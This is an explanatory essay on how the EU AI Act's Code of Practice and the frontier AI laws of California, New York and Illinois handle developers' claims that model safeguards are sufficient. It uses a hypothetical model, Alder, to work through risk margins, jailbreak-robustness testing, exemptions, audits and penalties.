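Suppose Alder's developer will accept a yearly risk of at most 1.5%. As in the earlier example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success alone or 0.03% with Alder's full help. The developer expects 10% of them to get past the safeguards.

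| What turns out to be wrong | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| 20% of attackers get past the safeguards | 1.4% |
| Tests missed some of Alder's ability, and full help gives a 0.05% chance | 1.4% |
| Both | 1.8% |

The margin covers either mistake alone but not both together. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a developer could allow for one mistake at a time and claim to comply. The AI Office would have to decide whether that was enough.

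### What developers must show about safeguards

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, given how the developer plans to release the model. The more the developer's decision that the risks are acceptable depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. It must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. A claim like Anthropic's for Fable 5, whose release depended on extra safeguards, would therefore need much more testing than a claim about a weak model.

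The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, which is roughly a comparison of residual and inherent risk. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. If Alder's developer had written that its case would fail once a universal jailbreak became public, it would have to update the report when one did.

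These are the strongest sufficiency requirements in the four sets of rules, but they still let a developer describe risk with a word, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends its reasons for proceeding to the AI Office without delay. The Office may therefore receive the developer's argument before all the evidence.

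### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can skip some of this work, including external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also introduce no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that materially increases the risk.

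OpenAI skipped some biological tests on GPT-6 Luna for a similar reason. But the Code's version is sounder than comparing scores alone, because a model with the same scores and a weaker classifier would not qualify.

The choice of reference model is the weak point. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through an acceptance determination, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer could then rely on a conclusion that nobody had properly tested when it assesses a new model.

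The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Unlike Google's clause on matching rivals' security, the exemption applies only when attackers can already download a more capable model. But "less capable" has to mean less capable at the dangerous task, because a model that is worse at most things but better at virology would still be worth stealing.

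### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

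The Commission could therefore challenge a sufficiency claim directly, for instance by having experts try to jailbreak the released model. Whether it does will depend partly on staffing. In 2025 the experts who had chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to bring its recruitment closer to that of the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates.

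Even a well-staffed office will find it hard to compare developers' evaluations. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological evaluations. An official may therefore be unable to tell which of two models gives novices more help.

One of GovAI's nine recommendations is that developers report biological uplift in a standard format, which would mainly improve threshold determinations. Another priority, reporting how well safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse, concerns whether safeguards are sufficient. GovAI also wants developers to evaluate releases to trusted users, such as the release of Mythos 5, because these currently get less consistent attention.

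Another recommendation is to map each capability threshold to a named response. Officials could then easily check whether a company had responded, but they would still need evidence that the response worked. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### California's duty to publish and comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" a list of topics, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model.

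The law therefore mentions both judgements, but it does not define a dangerous capability or an adequate safeguard. Suppose Alder's developer writes in its framework that it will release a model once its safety committee has found the safeguards adequate. If the committee approves the release after reading a two-page memo, the developer has, on a plain reading, kept to its framework, even if the memo was wrong.

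A large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report must also cover "other steps" the developer took under its framework. The law does not list evidence that the safeguards work as a separate item, so how much of it appears depends on the framework.

The ban on misleading statements may be a stronger check on claims that safeguards are sufficient. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Alder's developer called its safeguards robust after its own red team had beaten them on the second day, the attorney general could use this rule against it.

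A developer that breaks any of these rules, including its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company required to have a framework. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also bears on the dispute about rivals' models. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion can therefore cover one of Alder's answers if a textbook contains similar information, but not if only a rival's chatbot provides it. The developer might still argue that Alder does not "materially contribute" to an attack that the rival's model would have made possible anyway.

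### New York's narrower final law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists almost the same topics. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This gives outsiders a better argument against a vague framework, but the act still sets no required level of safety. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

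The earlier bill in the New York State Senate went further, requiring a developer's testing procedure to evaluate whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A capability score alone could not have answered that question, because it is about risk. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing it with California's text almost word for word.

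New York may yet go beyond California, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps specify what evidence a framework must call for, though companies might dispute its authority to do so.

### What an Illinois auditor could check

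Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law on the same model. Its main addition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in 2028. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework and cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

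How much such an audit can establish depends on what the company has promised. Three promises like those in the frameworks discussed earlier show the range:

| Promise | What an auditor could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every known jailbreak within 24 hours | Whether the company's records show that it did | Whether 24 hours is fast enough |
| Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Whether a repeat of the test gives that rate | Whether disguised questions get through |
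| Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Whether the right people reviewed the evidence and made that finding | Whether the finding was correct |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move to "independent verification". The audits should expose a company that skips its own tests or misses its deadlines. But an audit is easier to pass if a company promises little, so audits and fines both give lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments from a framework.

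A yearly audit may also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, so by the time an auditor finished examining a model, most customers could have stopped using it.

### Should developers set the sufficiency standard?

The best argument for leaving the standard to developers is that nobody yet knows what it should be. A regulator that had required a particular classifier in early 2025 might have locked in a design that Anthropic has since improved on. A general duty to be reasonable has the opposite problem of being too vague. California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 would have required "reasonable safeguards", subject to outside audits, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, but a developer could not have known in advance what a court would accept.

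The same analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Publication rules avoid some of that risk because they let outsiders compare companies' approaches before legislators choose one. They also have industry support. Anthropic backed SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

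That support is less reassuring than it sounds, because these laws let each company write the standard it must meet. The company earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people an attack would harm have no part in the decision. A careful company may also lose customers to a rival with a looser standard. The second half of the warning that the Assembly quotes is that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

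*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before deployment would reduce that risk. Illinois requires a weaker check, since its auditors review compliance once a year and need not test a model before its release.

The case for letting developers choose the safeguards is convincing, because they know their systems best and the technology changes quickly. The case for letting them decide how much risk the public should bear is much weaker. Knowing how a classifier works does not qualify a company to decide that a 0.2-point rise in the yearly risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Legislators could set that limit and let companies choose how to stay within it, as aviation regulators do. For now, though, they would have to enforce it with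 risk estimates, and a company's estimate could be several times higher or lower than its critics'.
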